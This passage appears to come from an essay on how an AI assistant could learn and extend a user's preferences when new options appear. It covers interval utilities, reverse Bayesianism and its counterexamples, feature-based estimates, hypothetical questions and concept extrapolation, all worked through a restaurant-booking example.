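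Some people will have no preference over a range of probabilities. If someone prefers D to the gamble when p is below 0.6, prefers the gamble when p is above 0.9, and can't decide in between, a single number for D would be too precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to give each option an interval of numbers and count one option as better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. With an interval from 0.6 to 0.9, D is worse than A and better than C, but not ranked against B. The encyclopedia treats overlapping intervals as indifference, but we can also treat them as incomparability. For Sartre's student, we could give the two versions of joining the Free French the numbers 0.6 and 0.5, and staying at home the interval from 0.3 to 0.8. This keeps his preference for the better terms without ranking either version against staying at home.

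Calibrating a new option against old ones assumes that its arrival doesn't change how the agent ranks the old gambles. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, adopt a version of this assumption as an axiom called invariant risk preferences, which requires that the ranking of lotteries not depend on which actions the agent is considering. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, reports that an experiment he ran with Ma in 2017 did not reject this kind of invariance. But the participants only became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, which was unlikely to change how they saw the rest of their lives.

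A more basic limit is that if the diner has never eaten Danish food, gambles measure only her guess about how much she would like it. She can correct a bad guess after one dinner. But for experiences that change a person's preferences, which the philosopher Laurie Paul calls transformative, it isn't clear whether the guess should be based on the preferences she has beforehand or those she will have afterwards.

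### Carrying over preferences about features

The assistant may be able to estimate D's utility without asking about it, if the diner's old preferences depended on features that D also has. Suppose these are the quality of the food and the travel time:

| Restaurant | Food quality out of 10 | Minutes away | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 20 | ? |

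The formula 0.3 + 0.1 × quality − 0.02 × minutes fits the three old utilities exactly. It gives D a utility of 0.9, just below A's and close to the 0.85 from the gambles.

The formula has three adjustable numbers and there are only three old restaurants, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. A different formula, in which each extra point of quality adds 0.2 and each doubling of the travel time subtracts 0.1, also fits the old utilities perfectly, but it gives D a utility of 1.1 and ranks it first. Comparing D directly with A could rule out one of the formulas, and the answer would also help to rank later restaurants.

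Adding up the values of features also requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong assumptions of preference independence. How the diner trades food quality against travel time must not depend on the other features. Suppose she took the bus to all the old restaurants, but would reach the Danish one by a ferry ride that she enjoys. The weight on minutes came from bus journeys and doesn't apply to the ferry. The Danish restaurant may also have a feature that none of the old ones had, such as a kitchen in the middle of the dining room, and her old preferences don't show how much she would value that.

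Some researchers doubt that people's overall preferences come from stable preferences about features. The encyclopedia describes the view that people construct an overall preference when asked for one, that the context and framing of the question influence the result, and that the feature preferences are often rationalisations made up afterwards. It also notes that habit partly determines which foods people like. A formula fitted to the diner's old choices may therefore predict her first reaction to Danish food well enough, but not whether she will acquire a taste for it.

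### Hypothetical questions

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong notes that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. He proposes to define the others by how a person would react to a short intervention, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on a background television. The intervention makes her imagine two situations and judge, more or less strongly, that one is better. She doesn't have to say the judgement aloud.

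The intervention has to be short and the first of its kind within some period, such as a week, so that it doesn't change the person too much. No one could try every possible intervention on her, so an AI system would have to predict her reactions.

A one-step hypothetical is a question about an issue the person hasn't considered before. Armstrong's examples include unfamiliar thought experiments and the question of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up. The aim is to find out how she would react as she is now, not what she would think if she were wiser or better informed.

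One reader asked Armstrong whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to in order to stay consistent. He answered that it was "a bit of both". He expects the answers to depend on phrasing and timing, and to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. He says that people sticking to an arbitrary answer isn't relevant, because nobody carries out most of the interventions.

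That reply deals with the after-effects of a question, but not with the worry that the wording produced the reaction. Even if we correctly predict how she would react to a leading question, her reaction may come from the wording rather than from her preferences.

Armstrong's point about patterns suggests how an assistant could tell the difference. Suppose it predicts the diner's choice between D and B under ten different phrasings. Five mention only that D is Danish, and five add that it serves mostly pickled herring. If she would choose D in all of the first five and none of the others, the average of 50 per cent is misleading, because she fairly clearly dislikes herring and hadn't thought of it when told only that D is Danish. If her predicted answers change with the order of the two names or the time of day, she probably has no preference yet, and the assistant shouldn't record one.

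### When a discovery changes the probabilities

A new possibility can also change the value of an old option. Suppose the Afghan restaurant serves one dish each evening, and the diner thinks it will be lamb with probability 0.6 and chicken with probability 0.4. Lamb is worth 1 to her and chicken 0.5, so dinner there has an expected utility of 0.8. She then discovers that the restaurant sometimes serves fish, which she hadn't considered, and has to decide how to revise her probabilities.

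Standard Bayesian theory describes how to respond to evidence about possibilities already under consideration, so it doesn't answer this directly. Under Karni and Vierø's rule of reverse Bayesianism, the old probabilities keep their ratios. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the diner gives fish a probability of 0.1, lamb and chicken share the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions. Lamb gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and chicken gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

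Schipper points out that the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. That probability can change the diner's choice. If she values fish at 0 and could have a dinner worth 0.75 elsewhere, she should still go to the Afghan restaurant if the probability of fish is below 6.25 per cent, but should eat elsewhere if it is above that. An agent who expects surprises can reserve some probability for them. In one of Schipper's examples, someone draws balls from an urn and gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When she first draws a green ball, she divides that last quarter between green and the colours she still hasn't seen. Red and blue keep their probabilities, and therefore their ratio.

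The rule is appealing because merely thinking of a new possibility seems to give no reason to favour one old possibility over another. For example, learning that fish is on the menu doesn't make lamb more likely relative to chicken. Sometimes, though, the discovery does give evidence about the old possibilities.

### Counterexamples to keeping the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to mere friendship. If you started at 80 per cent for an affair and 20 per cent for friendship, you might reasonably end up at 30 and 70. The rule would require the odds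 to stay at 4 to 1.

The same thing can happen when a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, you don't know whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. It occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and likely to choose an easy film, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you thought the two genres equally likely, but now give easy language a probability of 0.8. If 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller becomes

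0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Steele and Stefánsson consider several replies. A defender could say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule doesn't apply. They find this ad hoc, and the rule would then place few constraints on ordinary cases. Another reply is that you already knew about the cinema's owner and should have expected a thriller all along. They answer that you couldn't make this inference before it occurred to you that films could differ in how difficult their language is.

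A more promising reply divides the change into two steps. First you become aware of the party, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then you revise your probabilities because of what the party would explain. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, since you have learned nothing more after thinking of the party. This objection seems a little harsh, because people often draw conclusions some time after they first think of something. But if the second step can change the ratios by any amount, the rule puts no limit on your final probabilities.

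Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) raises a different problem with two examples. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing from the shower and assign probability 0.5 to each of them being the singer. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. You then realise that there might be another tenant. If the ratios between your old probabilities must stay the same, "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" must remain equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

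In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you think has a lion on its tails side. Heads gets 0.5, and so do tails and "the lion". You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge instead of a lion. The structure is the same, but the sensible responses differ:

| | Before | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other tenant | – | 0.2 |
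| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stonehenge | – | 0.1 |

In the flat example, you keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, while in the coin example you keep the ratio between heads and tails, because a different picture doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails up. Mahtani shows that a restricted version of the rule, proposed by Steele and Stefánsson, works for the flat but fails for the coin. It would allow 0.45 for heads, 0.45 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge, which gives tails a total of 0.55. The softmax rule made a similar mistake when it kept the ratio between the car and the first of two identical buses.

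Mahtani concludes that you already had some attitude to the possibilities that hadn't occurred to you. Suppose you are visiting a flat and learn that another tenant is singing. You would be only mildly surprised if this were your first visit and the flat looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had visited often and your friends had never mentioned anyone else. She explains the difference by dispositions you already had, such as how you would have bet if asked. Such dispositions aren't always a good guide. A diner might be disposed to bet at even odds that any restaurant with a pleasant name is good, but that would give her no reason to believe that a particular restaurant is good when she hears its name.

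Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that the agent must first revise her set of possibilities and only then extend her beliefs to it. We can think of the first task as choosing a translation map from the old possibilities to the new ones. In the flat, we match the old possibility that Bob is singing with the same possibility in the new set, and add the other tenant beside it. With the coin, we match tails with "lion or Stonehenge". Given the map, keeping the ratios produces a sensible answer in both cases. But the ratios don't help us choose the map. For that, we need to know that fair coins land tails up half the time whatever the picture, and that another tenant is another person who might be singing.

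De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. She treats every growth in awareness as learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities, as when "a new colour" turns out to include green. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the rule by allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities.

Schipper shows that even a small doubt about the old probabilities can make an agent appear to break the rule. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in a model on which two possibilities are equally likely, and 1 per cent confident in one on which the first is twice as likely as the second. She acts on the model she trusts most. A discovery then splits both possibilities into finer ones, and each model can be extended to cover them in many ways. If she spreads her 99 per cent evenly over 100 extensions of the first model,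 each gets 0.99 per cent. If she considers only one extension of the second model, it gets the full 1 per cent, so she now acts on that one. The ratio she acts on has changed from 1:1 to 2:1, although every extension kept the ratio of its original model.

Schipper presents this as either a criticism of the rule or a way to generalise it. The effect depends on the agent acting on a single favourite model. If she averaged over all the models, the probability of the first possibility would be about 50.2 per cent both before and after the discovery.

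### When a concept no longer applies cleanly

Estimating utilities from features assumes that the features still make sense for the new option. Armstrong calls the failure of this assumption "model splintering", in which a concept or goal that was clear enough in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous when the model has to cover new situations. His term for safely extending the concept or goal to those situations is "concept extrapolation".

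Suppose the assistant has learned from 40 restaurants that the diner likes "authentic" ones. In every restaurant she called authentic, a family cooked the food of its home country and wrote the menu in its own language. In the others, neither was true. The Danish restaurant has a menu in Danish but belongs to an international chain, and the assistant can't tell from her old ratings whether she would call it authentic. The ratings fit "the menu is in the cooks' language" and "a family does the cooking" equally well, because the two features always occurred together.

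The assistant can detect this problem by looking for new options in which features that used to occur together no longer do. If it doesn't know which features to check, it can train several models that all reproduce the old ratings but disagree as much as possible about the new restaurants. Their disagreements show possible ways to extend the concept, and the assistant has little reason to worry about restaurants on which they agree. The same test could work for a reward model scoring unfamiliar responses, provided that the models being compared differ and don't all make the same mistake.

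Suppose the two candidates give the following utilities:

| Restaurant | If the menu matters | If family cooking matters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The candidates agree about the old restaurants, so taking the worst case or an average can't change the order of A, B and C, and both methods satisfy the restriction condition. Only D's place is uncertain. If A is full, an assistant that judges each restaurant by its worst case books B. One that maximises expected utility books D only if p, the probability that the menu is what matters, is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent), because D's expected utility, 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), must exceed B's 0.7.

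It may be better to ask her first. If the candidates are equally likely, booking B gives 0.7 on average, while asking and then booking the better restaurant gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption reduces the value to her by less than 0.1. Her answer will also help with every later restaurant that has one of the two features but not the other.

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tested concept extrapolation in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, ordinary agents tend to run past it to the end. Armstrong and colleagues reported that their method solved this problem without any new reward information from the changed levels. The result is encouraging, but extrapolating a concept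 like authenticity is much harder than choosing between two obvious goals in a game. The diner might have been responding to the menu, the cooking, the small dining rooms, the absence of advertising or some combination of these, and the assistant's list of candidates may not include the right one.

A longer list makes that less likely, but it also makes the cautious rule reject more unfamiliar restaurants, because each additional candidate can lower D's worst case but never raise it. With enough candidates, almost every unfamiliar restaurant will have a terrible worst case, so the assistant will keep booking the same few places and never collect the evidence that could shorten the list.

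If the diner can't answer the question, the assistant could suggest a single dinner at D. The two candidates are equally likely, so D's expected utility is 0.55, which is 0.15 less than B's. If she likes D, she gains 0.2 each time she later goes there instead of B, and if not, she goes back to B. The average gain is 0.1 per later dinner, so two later dinners more than make up for the expected loss of 0.15 on the trial. The calculation would be very different for an option she could not give up after one try.
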